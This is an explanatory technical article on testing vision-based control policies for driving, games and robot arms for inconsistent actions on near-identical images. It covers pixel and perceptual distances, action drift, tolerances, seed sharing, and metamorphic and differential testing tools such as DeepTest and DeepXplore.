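# Inconsistent actions on near-identical images: testing vision-based control policies for brittleness

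## Vision-based policies and inconsistent actions

A vision-based control policy is a trained function that turns camera images into actions. Such policies steer cars, move robot arms and play video games from the screen. In current systems the function is almost always a neural network, which learns how to choose actions from recorded examples or from trial and error. Some trained policies do well in testing but then choose a clearly different action when the image changes in a way that a person would overlook or dismiss, such as a slightly turned camera or a different tablecloth. A policy is brittle if it performs well in familiar conditions but fails under small changes that should not matter. Not every change of action is a fault, though, and much of the difficulty in testing for brittleness is telling which ones are.

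### What a policy receives and what it outputs

*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) defines a policy as a function from the observations a controller can receive to the actions it can take. The contents of an observation vary a good deal. The game-playing policies in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) received the last four screen images together, each in greyscale and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. Using several images matters in a game like Pong, a simple video version of table tennis, because a single image shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving.

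Robot policies usually receive more than images. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kadam and Parsa (2026) write the observation at time t as o_t = [I_t, ℓ_t, q_t], where I_t is the images from one or more cameras, ℓ_t is an instruction in words, and q_t is the robot's own state, such as its joint positions. Most of the recent policies they survey use only the current observation, because long histories take a lot of computation to process and a policy that trains on them can learn to rely on cues that do not cause the correct action. Without memory, a policy must choose an action from a single observation, even when two moments look alike but call for different actions.

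A game-playing policy outputs a discrete choice. The network scores every available move, and the controller takes the one with the highest score. A robot arm needs a continuous command, which is a list of numbers. In the experiments in *It's Not Just More Demos* (D'urso, Roy and colleagues, 2026), one simulated arm took seven numbers per step to move, turn and open or close its gripper, and a two-armed robot took fourteen joint values. Many robot policies now predict H future actions at once, a short sequence called an action chunk. GR00T N1, NVIDIA's policy for humanoid robots, outputs sixteen actions at a time.

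These forms affect what it means for an action to differ. A discrete policy either switches moves or does not, but a continuous command shifts slightly with almost any change in the image, so the tester has to set a tolerance. Some policies also draw their action at random from a distribution and can produce different actions for the same image. In *RoboCasa-Shift*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the action sequences of a later GR00T version, N1.5, did not repeat until they started both runs of a comparison from the same random seed.

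### How policies learn

In reinforcement learning, the policy acts and receives a numerical reward, such as points in a game, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to raise the total reward the policy can expect over time. A deep Q-network, or DQN, does this indirectly by estimating, for each available action, the reward that would follow from taking that action now and playing as well as possible afterwards. It then takes the action with the highest estimate. Other algorithms adjust the action probabilities directly. In either case, the policy gathers its own training data by acting, so the choice of algorithm and even the network's random starting weights influence which situations it encounters. Huang and colleagues point out that two policies for the same game could therefore learn to extract quite different features from the same screen.

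Imitation learning starts from recordings of an expert instead. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the network learns to predict the action the expert took at each recorded observation. This can work with very little data: D'urso and colleagues trained one policy on 50 demonstrations and another on 200, and both succeeded in at least 90% of runs under familiar conditions. But the network only learns about situations the expert got into. The developers of ALVINN, a network that steered a van in the late 1980s, noticed that a careful human driver never strays far from the road and so never shows the network how to get back. Appearance presumably poses a similar problem. If every demonstration took place on the same table under the same lamp, the data don't show that the table's colour is irrelevant.

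A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a robot policy made by taking a vision-language model, already trained on large amounts of images and text from the web, and training it further to output robot actions. The term dates from 2023 and RT-2, a model that expressed robot actions as text tokens, the units in which language models read and write. Newer VLA models more often generate a chunk of continuous actions by starting from random noise and refining it step by step. Kadam and Parsa put most recent models at three to seven billion parameters. Web knowledge helps these models follow instructions and recognise objects missing from the robot data, but results so far are mixed on whether they also cope with visual changes such as a new tablecloth or a turned camera.

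### Closed loop and rollout

A policy operates in a closed loop, in which each action changes the world and therefore the next image the policy receives. A rollout is one complete run, from the start of the task to success or a time limit. In the tests reported in *rMuscle* (2026), a paper on making VLA models run faster, a robot typically went through 4 to 40 cycles per task, each consisting of observing, computing a chunk of actions and executing it.

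The loop can soften a bad action or make it worse. If a robot arm veers left, the next image may show the error and allow the policy to correct it. But if a car veers left, the next image may show the road from an angle that was absent from training, and the policy may choose an even worse action. Action chunks complicate this because the robot does not act on new images while it executes a chunk. Running long chunks this way weakens the response to disturbances, according to *FutureRTC* (2026), while short chunks tend to make the motion jerky. In a rollout of only four chunks, one misread image determines about a quarter of the actions.

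### One frame of Pong

The best-known example of the problem comes from Huang and colleagues, who tested a DQN policy playing Pong. Given the original frame, the policy chooses a good move. The researchers then slightly change the brightness of the frame's pixels, in a pattern they compute from the network itself. Given the altered frame, the policy chooses a different move, misses the ball and loses the point. The changes are so small that the two frames are identical once stored at 8 bits per pixel. Eight bits allow 256 shades of grey, about 0.004 apart on the network's input scale of 0 to 1, so small enough changes disappear in rounding, but the network receives the unrounded values.

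The ball is in the same place in both frames and the right move is the same, so the policy had no reason to act differently. The example does not show how often this happens naturally. Someone had to compute the pattern and add it to the frame between the screen and the network. A dusty lens would be unlikely to produce it, and saving the frame as an ordinary image would have erased it.

Huang and colleagues also changed a few pixels of a frame by a large amount. The computed change added a fake ball below the real one, and the policy again lost the point. But this change is visible, and a person who suddenly saw two balls might hesitate too, so it is much less clear that the original and altered frames show the same situation.

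### Changed actions and inconsistent actions

A near-identical pair is two images that a person would treat as the same situation for the task at hand. A changed action is a difference between the policy's actions on the two images that exceeds a stated tolerance, and it is not necessarily a fault. An inconsistent action is a changed action where the correct action is the same for both images, which makes it a fault.

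Suppose a robot is reaching for a cup and someone swaps the tablecloth. This change is task-preserving because the correct reach stays the same, so a policy that now reaches elsewhere has acted inconsistently. If someone instead moves the cup by three centimetres, the image looks much the same, but the change is task-changing because the reach has to follow the cup. The definition of a visually robust policy in *What to Ignore, What to React* (2026) requires actions to stay approximately the same under irrelevant changes and to shift meaningfully when the target object changes, for instance in position. *Beyond Appearance Shifts* (2026) has a similar pair of requirements and extends them to the instruction, where naming a different target object should send the robot somewhere else.

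The second requirement, that a policy's action should change when the correct action does, is easy to forget. A policy that ignored its camera would never produce an inconsistent action, but it would be useless. Some policies seem to come fairly close to this. Kadam and Parsa report that two VLA models, OpenVLA and π0, succeeded in over 90% of runs on the standard version of LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, but in none once testers moved the objects slightly from their training positions. Moving the objects changed the correct motion, and total failure fits a policy that replays a memorised one. The models may well have failed because their actions stayed the same.

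A task can also have more than one correct action. For example, a gripper can often take a cube from the left or the right. D'urso and colleagues measure how much a policy's action changes between paired images, and they note that this quantity "is not an expert action error". Both actions may differ from the expert's, and a large change may be a switch to an equally good alternative. A changed action is therefore worth examining, but whether it is a mistake depends on what the task allowed at that moment.

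### What an average score hides

Developers mostly report one number for a policy, the share of rollouts that succeed. Inconsistent actions may not lower this number, because the control loop sometimes corrects them. If the arm veers and recovers, the rollout still counts as a success.

It can also miss changes that do affect the outcome. Wang and colleagues ran GR00T N1.5 on four household tasks in simulation, twenty starting situations each, and repeated every run with one thing altered and everything else held fixed, including the random seed. They then counted how many runs went from success to failure, N(S→F), and how many from failure to success, N(F→S). The drop in the success rate over N pairs depends only on the balance between the two:

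ΔSR = (N(S→F) − N(F→S)) / N

When Wang and colleagues turned the external camera by at most two degrees in each direction, four runs that had succeeded failed and four that had failed succeeded. The success rate therefore stayed the same, even though 8 of the 80 pairs changed outcome. With the lights at 60% of normal brightness, 12 pairs changed outcome and the success rate rose by 2.5 percentage points. They warn against taking the new successes as a sign that the policy improved. They tested only one policy because the two others they screened were too weak on the unaltered tasks. They also compared outcomes of whole runs rather than actions on single images, so their results don't show how many inconsistent actions led to the changed outcomes.

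Pooling different conditions also hides large differences between them. One of D'urso and colleagues' policies, which hands a cube from one arm to the other, succeeded in 96% of runs in its familiar setting. Across 22 visual conditions that left the correct action unchanged, it averaged 30%, with a low of 4%. Larger models show a milder version of the same pattern. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) extends LIBERO with seven kinds of change. OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, scored 97.1% on standard LIBERO and 69.6% overall on LIBERO-Plus. Its LIBERO-Plus score was 93.3% with new backgrounds, 56.4% with a moved camera and 31.9% with a different starting pose of the robot. The last figure is little evidence of inconsistent actions, because a different starting pose changes the task. The spread was still present a year later. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that its robot policy, which builds on a model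 for predicting future observations, scored 87.8% overall on the same benchmark but only 60.9% under camera changes.

### From image classifiers to robots

The research began with image classifiers, networks that name what a picture shows. As Huang and colleagues recount, earlier work had found that a tiny computed change could make a classifier mislabel a picture that looked the same to a person. In 2017 they extended this work to game-playing agents, where mistakes lower the score. In 2017 and 2018, tools such as DeepTest and DeepRoad altered road images and checked whether driving networks still behaved as before. Mazouni and colleagues noted in 2023 that most work on verifying neural networks still examined single decisions, such as a classifier's, and left out the sequence of decisions that a policy makes. Work from 2025 and 2026 has largely turned to robot policies, especially VLA models,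 and to changes that might occur in a kitchen or workshop, such as moved cameras, different lighting, and clutter near the target.

Someone evaluating a vision-based controller must first define how similar two images must be to count as near-identical, and how much two actions must differ to count as inconsistent. They can then find pairs by altering an image, computing the smallest change that flips the action, or searching recorded data for similar moments that received different actions. For each changed action, they need to check whether the correct action was really the same for both images and, if so, whether the fault makes the task fail in closed loop. They can then look for the cause, try to make the policy less sensitive, and, where the mathematics permits, prove that no small change can alter the action. Finally, they decide how far to trust the controller, and for what uses.

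## Defining a near-identical pair and a changed action

Defining a near-identical pair and a changed action requires a measure of how much two images differ, a measure of how much two actions differ, and a threshold for each. The same policy can look steady or brittle depending on these choices.

### Pixel distances

To a computer, a greyscale image is a list of brightness values, one per pixel, often on a scale from 0 to 1. The simplest way to compare images x and x′ is to look for the pixel p that changed the most:

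largest single-pixel change = max_p |x_p − x′_p|

The Euclidean distance combines the changes at all pixels:

Euclidean distance = √( Σ_p (x_p − x′_p)² )

Both are quick to calculate and convenient for searches and proofs, but neither reflects what the pixels show. Suppose an 84 by 84 frame has a dark left half (brightness 0.1) and a bright right half (0.9), with a bright two-by-two-pixel ball on the dark side.

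| Change to the frame | Largest single-pixel change | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| The whole image shifts right by one pixel | 0.8 | 7.5 |
| Every pixel darkens by 0.05 | 0.05 | 4.2 |
| The ball moves ten pixels | 0.8 | 2.3 |

Moving the ball produces the smallest Euclidean distance, but it is the only change here that could require a different action. The largest single-pixel change is the same for the shift and the moved ball. Any limit on either distance that allows the first two changes therefore also allows the third.

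People often miss a one-pixel shift. Ghildyal and Liu (2022), in *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, showed 30 people pairs of photographs side by side, each 256 pixels square, and asked whether the two were the same. Participants answered "same" for 80.7% of pairs with a one-pixel shift, compared with 93.3% of identical pairs. The share fell to 56.0% at two pixels and 34.7% at three. Participants knew that some pairs contained a shift, so a casual viewer would probably notice fewer. People can also notice a shift without treating it as a new situation; a driver who spots a three-pixel shift in a picture of a road, for example, would still steer the same way.

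Small objects cause trouble in training too. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, studied world models, which are networks that predict a game's next frames from earlier frames and actions. In the predicted games, balls vanished or reversed direction for no reason. The researchers suspected that the ball counted for too little in an error calculated over the whole image, so they added a second error that covers only the ball:

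error in region = Σ_p m_p (x_p − x̂_p)² / max(1, Σ_p m_p)

Here x̂ is the predicted image, and m_p is 1 on the ball and 0 elsewhere. In the example frame, moving the ball gives an average squared change of about 0.0007 over the whole image but 0.64 over the ball's original four pixels. Policies trained inside the world models scored better with the extra term for four of the five models, though all remained far from a perfect score. A tester could use the same calculation to check that an altered image leaves the important object unchanged, but someone has to identify that object first.

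### Perceptual distance

A perceptual distance estimates how different two images look to a person. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) introduced the usual one, LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. LPIPS runs both images through a vision network, typically one trained to classify photographs, and compares the network's internal activations.

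At layer l, the network produces a list of activations for each position (i, j) in the image. LPIPS rescales each list to length one, which gives y_l(i,j) for the first image and y′_l(i,j) for the second. It multiplies the difference between them, entry by entry (⊙), by a list of weights w_l, and squares the length of the result. It then averages over the layer's H_l × W_l positions and adds up the layers:

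d(x, x′) = Σ_l (1 / (H_l W_l)) Σ_(i,j) ‖w_l ⊙ (y_l(i,j) − y′_l(i,j))‖²

The weights come from human judgements. Viewers saw a small patch of a photograph and two distorted copies, and picked the copy closer to the original. Even with all weights equal, network activations agreed with the viewers 67 to 69% of the time, compared with 63% for Euclidean distance. People agreed with one another only 73.9% of the time, so no measure could have scored much higher. Blur accounts for part of the gain, because it greatly changes how an image looks but barely changes its pixel values.

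Small shifts affect LPIPS less than Euclidean distance, but they still affect it. Ghildyal and Liu took triplets like those above, shifted both distorted copies by one pixel and counted how often each measure's ranking of the two changed. On 256-pixel images, the ranking changed in 2.8% of cases for LPIPS and 3.6% for Euclidean distance. On 64-pixel images, it changed in 6.8% and 12.3%. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) reports a similar weakness on a test of whether people can tell two patches apart. A two-pixel shift lowered the scores of two versions of LPIPS by about 3 and 7 points, and those of two older measures by about 18. Deliberate search can produce worse cases. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) describes earlier work that constructed similar-looking images with a large LPIPS distance between them.

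The main drawback of LPIPS for control is that it measures appearance without considering the task. Zhang and colleagues used small patches partly so that the meaning of a scene would influence viewers less. They also note that similarity depends on context, and ask whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle. The answer would differ between a robot that sorts by colour and one that sorts by shape.

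LPIPS can still reveal a poorly chosen pixel limit. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, applied it to frames from Atari games. In Pong, a change computed to keep pixel distance as small as possible had an LPIPS distance of 0.61, while a three-degree rotation had a distance of 0.10. But LPIPS is based on human judgements of photographs, so it is uncertain how well these numbers match what people see on a game screen.

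### The same task state

The tester can also ignore appearance and ask whether the same things are in the same places. D'urso and colleagues write an image as o = g(x, η). Here x is the task state, such as the positions and orientations of the robot and the objects, and η covers visual factors such as lighting and background. The function g turns the two into an image. A pair keeps x and the robot's own readings q, and changes only η:

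(g(x, η_c), q) and (g(x, η_n), q)

The subscripts c and n stand for the clean and the altered setting. D'urso and colleagues also require the expert's action to be the same in both. In a simulator, the tester can meet these conditions exactly by rendering one state under both settings. The two images may still differ greatly, for example if one shows a kitchen at noon and the other shows it by lamplight. A strict pixel limit would exclude that pair, though a person would reach for the cup in the same way in both. The pair with the moved ball fails the same-action requirement, however few pixels the ball covers.

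The task state x must be complete. In Pong, it must include the ball's speed and direction as well as its position. If the policy remembers earlier images, those must match too. Wang and colleagues alter only one thing between paired runs, and they check separately that the simulator states are identical.

The correct action may change even with every object in place. A new object beside the cup can block the arm, and a cloth under a cube may raise it slightly. D'urso and colleagues restricted their alterations by hand to avoid this, and they do not claim that every added object or cloth is harmless. They also note that a shadow can carry information about an object's position. An alteration that removes the shadow may also remove evidence that the policy had good reason to use.

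With a real robot, the tester can't read the exact task state from the camera, but can fix the objects in place and change only the lighting, or measure positions separately and accept some error. It is probably most workable to define pairs by task state and also report the pixel or perceptual distance between the images, because a changed action is much more surprising after a barely visible alteration than after the lights go out.

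### Measuring the difference between actions

For a policy that scores discrete actions, the simplest rule is to check whether the top-ranked action has changed. If Q(x, a) is the score for action a on image x, the action has changed when

argmax_a Q(x, a) ≠ argmax_a Q(x′, a)

This rule needs no tolerance, but it counts a switch between two nearly tied actions the same as a switch from an excellent action to a terrible one. Some switches also make no difference. Lu and colleagues list six actions for Pong: three paddle motions, each with or without the fire button. The button starts play after a reset, so during a rally "up" and "up with fire" should have the same effect. The tester should merge such actions before counting switches.

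Requiring exact equality is too strict for a continuous action. *DeepRoad* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) made road images look snowy or rainy and compared the steering angles that driving networks predicted for the original and altered versions. It first required the two angles to be equal, then relaxed the rule because a slightly different angle may still be safe. Its final rule counts the action as changed if |a − a′| > ε, where a and a′ are the two angles and ε is the tolerance in degrees.

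Robot arms need a way to combine several numbers with different units. D'urso and colleagues use action drift, which they introduced for choosing extra training data. Over a set of time steps T, it is

d = (1/|T|) Σ_t ‖N(a_t′) − N(a_t)‖₂

where a_t and a_t′ are the policy's actions on the two images at time t, and N puts each action dimension on a common scale using statistics from the training demonstrations. A natural choice for N is to subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. The mean then cancels out, and each difference becomes a multiple of the normal spread.

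Suppose a position command changes by 0.01 m between two images, and its spread in training was 0.02 m. Dividing the change by the spread gives 0.5 units. The gripper command changes by 2, with a training spread of 0.5, which gives 4 units. The drift for this time step is √(0.5² + 4²) ≈ 4.03, nearly all of it from the gripper. Scaling the same two changes differently can give a quite different drift.

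| Scale | Position | Gripper | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training spread of 0.02 m and 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 4.03 |
| None, position in metres | 0.01 | 2 | 2.00 |
| None, position in millimetres | 10 | 2 | 10.20 |
| Training spread of 0.002 m and 0.5 | 5 | 4 | 6.40 |

Without scaling, the choice between metres and millimetres decides which component dominates. Dividing by the training spread removes this dependence on units but makes the result depend on the demonstrations. In the last row, the demonstrations come from a precise task with little variation in position, so the same one-centimetre change counts for more than the gripper change. Drift therefore measures how large a change is relative to the expert's usual movements, which may not match how much harm it does. If the tester knows that the task tolerates an error of 5 mm, dividing by 5 mm gives a number that is easier to interpret.

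Averaging over time can hide a brief but serious change. If the drift is 4.03 at one step and zero at the next nine, the average is only 0.40. The largest change is therefore worth reporting too, and D'urso and colleagues record both the average and the maximum for each action dimension when they compare types of response. Drift also tends to grow with the number of dimensions. A change of one unit in every dimension gives a drift of 2.65 for a seven-number action and 3.74 for a fourteen-number one, so drifts from different robots are not directly comparable.

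Comparing action chunks also requires care, because a policy may predict far more than the robot executes. The policy in *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026) generates 50 steps of 32 numbers each, including padding, but the robot executes only the first 5 steps and uses 7 numbers from each. A comparison of full chunks would cover 1,600 values, of which only 35 affect the robot before the policy sees a new image.

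### Policies with random actions

When a policy samples its actions at random, its actions on two images may differ partly by chance. Suppose a policy goes left with probability 0.6 on one image and 0.4 on the other, and otherwise goes right. If the tester draws each action independently, the two actions differ 52% of the time. But two independent draws on the first image alone differ 48% of the time, so most of the apparent inconsistency comes from random sampling.

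The solution is to use the same random number to choose the action for both images. Let u be a random number between 0 and 1, and let the policy go left if u is below 0.6 on the first image or below 0.4 on the second. Two identical images would then always get the same action, while these two get different actions only when u falls between 0.4 and 0.6, which happens 20% of the time.

Many VLA models turn random noise into a chunk of actions by a method called flow matching. If the method adds no further randomness, the starting noise and the input determine the chunk. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) found in *$\widetilde{\varepsilon}$* that the same noise pushes actions in similar directions even when the image and instruction change. They tested three models with 64 noise samples and 120 inputs. The direction of the push closely followed the noise's average over the time steps. The cosine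 similarities were 0.98, 0.96 and 0.87, where 1 means identical directions.

Their mathematical model shows why sharing the noise helps. If the actions for a given input follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, ideal flow matching turns noise z into the chunk

A = μ + S z

where μ is the average chunk for that input and S describes how the actions vary around it. With the same noise for both images, the difference between the chunks is

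A′ − A = (μ′ − μ) + (S′ − S) z

If the images affect only the average, then S′ = S and the noise cancels completely. Real policies follow this model only approximately, so the tester should still repeat the comparison with several noise samples.

Lee and colleagues also measure how much the noise changes the generated actions when the input is fixed. They define M as the average squared distance between a generated chunk and the mean chunk for the same input. Two chunks generated from independent noise have an average squared distance of 2M, even if the image doesn't change. For GR00T N1.7 on one set of simulated tasks, M was 5.59. It fell to 1.53 after they trained the model to predict similar actions from a noise sample and its negative, and removed the noise's average over time before generating actions. A test that draws independent noise for each image could therefore make the original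 model look much more sensitive to image changes than it is.

Sharing only the starting noise is not always enough. The policy in *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise* adds fresh noise at each of its ten generation steps, so a fair comparison has to reuse all of those draws. Testers usually do this by giving both runs the same random seed. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) uses this method when testing changes of instruction, so that the simulator arranges the scene identically and the policy draws the same noise. Wang and colleagues set the seed once at the start of each run rather than at every step. Resetting it at every step could give the policy the same noise each time, and the findings of Lee and colleagues suggest that this might push the whole motion in one direction.

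If the tester cannot control the noise, D'urso and colleagues recommend using many action samples or summaries of their distribution. Comparing averages alone can mislead, because a policy that passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half has the same average path as one that drives straight into it. The tester also needs to compare how often each kind of action occurs.

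Two runs of one policy can end differently even with the same weights and paired seeds. *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026) reports that this happened in 28% of paired episodes. Other controls with unchanged weights reached 38%, and those in a companion study reached 45 to 58%. The suspected but unconfirmed cause is that the simulator's calculations on graphics processors do not repeat exactly, and action chunks amplify the differences. If 30% of pairs disagree by chance, the paper's formula implies that a comparison of 64 pairs can reliably detect only changes in success rate of about 19 percentage points or more. Comparing actions on stored images avoids the simulator, but it is still sensible to first run the policy twice on each image and compare the actions.

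### The local Lipschitz constant

Action differences depend on how much the image changed, so it is natural to divide one by the other. The local Lipschitz constant is the largest such ratio near a given image x:

L(x) = max ‖π(x′) − π(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖, over all x′ ≠ x within distance r of x

Here π is the policy, with any random noise held fixed, and r is the largest distance at which two images count as near. (Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, since there may be no image that reaches it.) If L(x) is 2, an image change of size 0.1 can alter the action by at most 0.2. *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* (2026) uses a related ratio to find unstable action chunks. It changes the starting noise instead of the image and divides the difference in actions by the square of the size of the noise change.

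The constant depends on the distances chosen for images and actions, and it describes the worst direction of image change, which may never occur in practice. It is also hard to determine, because trying many altered images gives only a lower bound, and an untried image might produce a larger ratio. For discrete actions, the ratio can become arbitrarily large near a decision boundary, where a tiny change in the image switches the action. In that case, it makes more sense to apply the constant to the action scores, which usually vary continuously.

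More importantly, the constant limits both the reactions that the policy should have and those it should not. In the example frame, moving the ball changes the image by 2.3 in Euclidean distance. If the correct action then changes by one unit, a policy that responds correctly needs a constant of at least 0.44 over that range. But the one-pixel shift changes the image by 7.5, so the same constant would allow the action to change by up to 3.3 units. A lower constant would guarantee more stability under the shift, but it would also prevent the policy from following the ball.

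### Choosing the tolerance

The tester will flag harmless differences if the tolerance is low and miss real faults if it is high. The DeepRoad results show how much the choice can matter. They give the number of image pairs for which each of three driving networks changed its steering angle by more than the tolerance.

| Network | Weather | 10° | 20° | 30° | 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | Snow | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
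| Chauffeur | Snow | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Rwightman | Snow | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Autumn | Rain | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur | Rain | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rwightman | Rain | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

Autumn does badly at any tolerance, but for Chauffeur in snow, raising the tolerance from 10 to 40 degrees removes 87% of the cases. The tolerance also changes how the networks compare, which a count at a single tolerance would hide. In rain, Chauffeur and Rwightman look about equally sensitive at 10 degrees, but at 40 degrees Chauffeur still has 71 cases and Rwightman has none.

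False alarms can outnumber real faults when faults are rare. Suppose 50 of 10,000 pairs contain an inconsistent action, and a tolerance flags 45 of them along with 1% of the other 9,950 pairs. The tester then has about 145 flagged pairs, fewer than a third of which are faults. Raising the tolerance would shorten the list but might miss some of the 45 faults.

The differences between repeated runs on the same image are a sensible lower limit for the tolerance, since anything smaller could be chance. Changes that ought to alter the action can help set the upper limit. *Beyond Appearance Shifts*, for instance, checks whether edits that change the task move a policy away from its original behaviour more decisively than edits that leave the task unchanged. If moving a cup shifts the action by three units and repeated runs differ by 0.3, a tolerance of one unit would be a reasonable start.

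A tolerance applied to each image separately can miss errors that build up. An arm that moves 2 mm too far to the left at every step passes a 5 mm tolerance each time, but after 50 steps it could be 10 cm off course unless the policy corrects the error using later images. A low tolerance therefore suits a search for suspicious pairs that someone will check afterwards. A claim that a policy is consistent needs a tolerance based on how much error the task can absorb, including error that accumulates over many steps.

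## Making pairs by altering an image

A tester can make a near-identical pair from any recorded frame by applying a task-preserving change, such as darkening the picture. The tester then runs the policy on both versions and checks whether the action changes. Repeating this over thousands of frames gives a count of changed actions for each kind of image change. The test is inexpensive to run because it doesn't require driving a car or moving a robot.

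If a policy uses several frames, the edit has to cover all of them in the way the real condition would. Two of the steering networks that Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) tested with a tool called DeepTest use several frames. Chauffeur predicts the steering angle from the last 100 images, and Rambo predicts it from the differences between three consecutive images. If the tester darkens only the newest frame, Rambo receives a sudden change across the whole picture. If the tester darkens all three frames equally, the differences stay almost the same and Rambo's input hardly changes.

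### Metamorphic relations

In software testing, an "oracle" is a way to determine the correct output for a given input. A steering network has no convenient oracle. There is usually no single correct steering angle, and Tian and colleagues point out that specifying the right behaviour for every road image would mean "recreating the logic of a human driver".

A metamorphic relation avoids the problem by stating how the output should respond to a known change in the input. In their paper on DeepRoad, Zhang and colleagues write it as

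p(f_I(i)) = f_O(p(i)), for every input i

where p is the program, f_I changes the input and f_O makes the matching change to the output. Someone who doesn't know the sine of 1.3 can still check that a program's answer for −1.3 is the negative of its answer for 1.3. For a steering network, f_I might add rain to the picture while f_O leaves the angle alone.

A relation can expose an error but can't confirm that an output is correct. For example, a program that returns zero for every input satisfies the sine relation. A violation also doesn't show which of the two outputs is wrong, since the policy may have steered badly in the sunny original and well in the rainy version.

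### Disagreement between networks

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, had no oracle to supply the correct answer, so they used differential testing, giving the same image to several networks with the same task and looking for disagreement. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) classes this as a pseudo-oracle because the other networks' outputs stand in for the unknown correct answer.

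For driving, Pei and colleagues trained three variants of DAVE-2, an NVIDIA design that steers from a front camera. The data came from a self-driving competition run by Udacity, an online education company, and consisted of 101,396 training images and 5,614 test images, each with the human driver's steering angle. DeepXplore starts from an image on which all the networks agree. It picks one network, j, and changes the image step by step to raise

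Σ_(k≠j) F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ f_n(x)

Here F_k(x)[c] is network k's score for the original answer c, so the sum keeps the other networks on that answer while the subtracted term pushes network j away from it. The last term, f_n(x), is the output of a neuron that no test has yet activated. Pei and colleagues included it by analogy with ordinary software testing, where testers try to run as much of the code as possible. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the relative weights of the terms.

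DeepXplore restricts its changes to keep the images plausible. It can imitate a change in lighting by adding the same amount to every pixel, cover one small rectangle, or imitate dirt on a lens by darkening many tiny patches. In the best-known example, a DAVE-2 network correctly turned left in the original image but turned right, into a guardrail, in a slightly darker one. DeepXplore reports thousands of errors across fifteen networks, but only three of these networks steer cars. The others recognise digits, classify photographs or detect malicious software.

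The method needs several networks and misses any mistake they share. Shared mistakes seem likely here, since the three steering networks had similar designs and learned from the same recordings. But when only one network's output changes after the edit, the others provide some evidence that the edit left the task unchanged.

### Blur, fog and rain

DeepTest uses metamorphic relations, so it needs only one network. Tian and colleagues altered Udacity frames in nine ways. They changed the brightness or contrast; shifted, scaled, sheared, rotated or blurred the frames; and added fog or rain with Photoshop filters. They tested three networks from the Udacity competition: Rambo, which came second; Chauffeur, which came third; and Epoch, a single-frame network that came sixth. All three are end-to-end networks, which combine the perception, planning and control that most driving systems divide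 among separate modules (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing*).

DeepTest tolerates an error in the steering angle up to a limit:

(θ̂_i − θ_ti)² ≤ λ MSE_orig

The human driver's angle is θ̂_i, the network's angle on the altered image is θ_ti, and MSE_orig is the network's average squared error on unaltered images. The tester chooses λ. This rule compares the network's angle with the human driver's, not with the network's own angle on the original image, so a violation could be an error the network already made on the original. Most violations appear to be new, however, because the average squared error was 0.41 on the violating images and 0.035 on their originals.

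A less accurate network also gets a more lenient test. Tian and colleagues scale the angles so that 25 degrees becomes 1. If the errors are on the same scale, λ = 5 allows Chauffeur, whose average squared error is 0.06, to be wrong by about 14 degrees, and Epoch, whose average is 0.10, to be wrong by about 18.

The choice of λ strongly affects the number of cases, especially for the simple edits, meaning everything except fog, rain and combinations of edits.

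| λ | Simple edits | Fog | Rain | Combined edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 | 1,148 |
| 3 | 2,414 | 5,452 | 1,483 | 930 |
| 5 | 330 | 4,448 | 741 | 820 |
| 10 | 3 | 2,801 | 63 | 597 |

At λ = 5 the total is 6,339 cases. Rambo in fog accounts for 4,112 of them, and Chauffeur accounts for 650 of the 741 cases in rain. Because the total depends heavily on these two combinations of network and weather effect, it would be a poor summary of how the three networks behave in general.

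Tian and colleagues inspected the cases at λ = 5 and judged 130 of them, about 2%, to be false positives, where the network's action was safe. They acknowledge that this judgement is subjective. The share was higher for simple edits: 27 of 330, or 8%. It would presumably be higher still at λ = 1, where smaller errors count.

Some false positives arise because the edit changes the task. Tian and colleagues shifted images by up to 100 pixels and rotated them by up to 30 degrees. A road picture shifted sideways resembles the view from a car that is off-centre in its lane, and a driver there would steer back. To exclude such edits, DeepTest keeps a simple edit at a given strength only if the network's average error under it stays close to the original:

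|MSE_edit − MSE_orig| ≤ ε

The counts for simple edits above use ε = 0.03. This filter removes extreme rotations, but it can hide widespread failures. If a network steered badly in almost every brightened image, its average error would rise and the filter would discard brightening altogether. The filter is therefore suited to finding occasional failures under edits that a network mostly handles. Tian and colleagues did not apply it to fog and rain, which may partly explain why those counts are so much higher.

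DeepTest chooses its combined edits with a search that favours edits that activate new neurons. The evidence for this guidance is mixed, since the correlation between the share of activated neurons and the steering angle was 0.78 for Epoch but only about −0.1 for Chauffeur and Rambo.

### Generated weather

Zhang and colleagues objected that DeepTest's weather looked unrealistic. Its fog resembled a dimmed photograph mixed with smoke, and its rain was lines drawn over a sharp picture, although real rain wets the camera and blurs the view. If a network steers badly on such an image, the cause may be the unrealistic weather rather than a flaw in the network.

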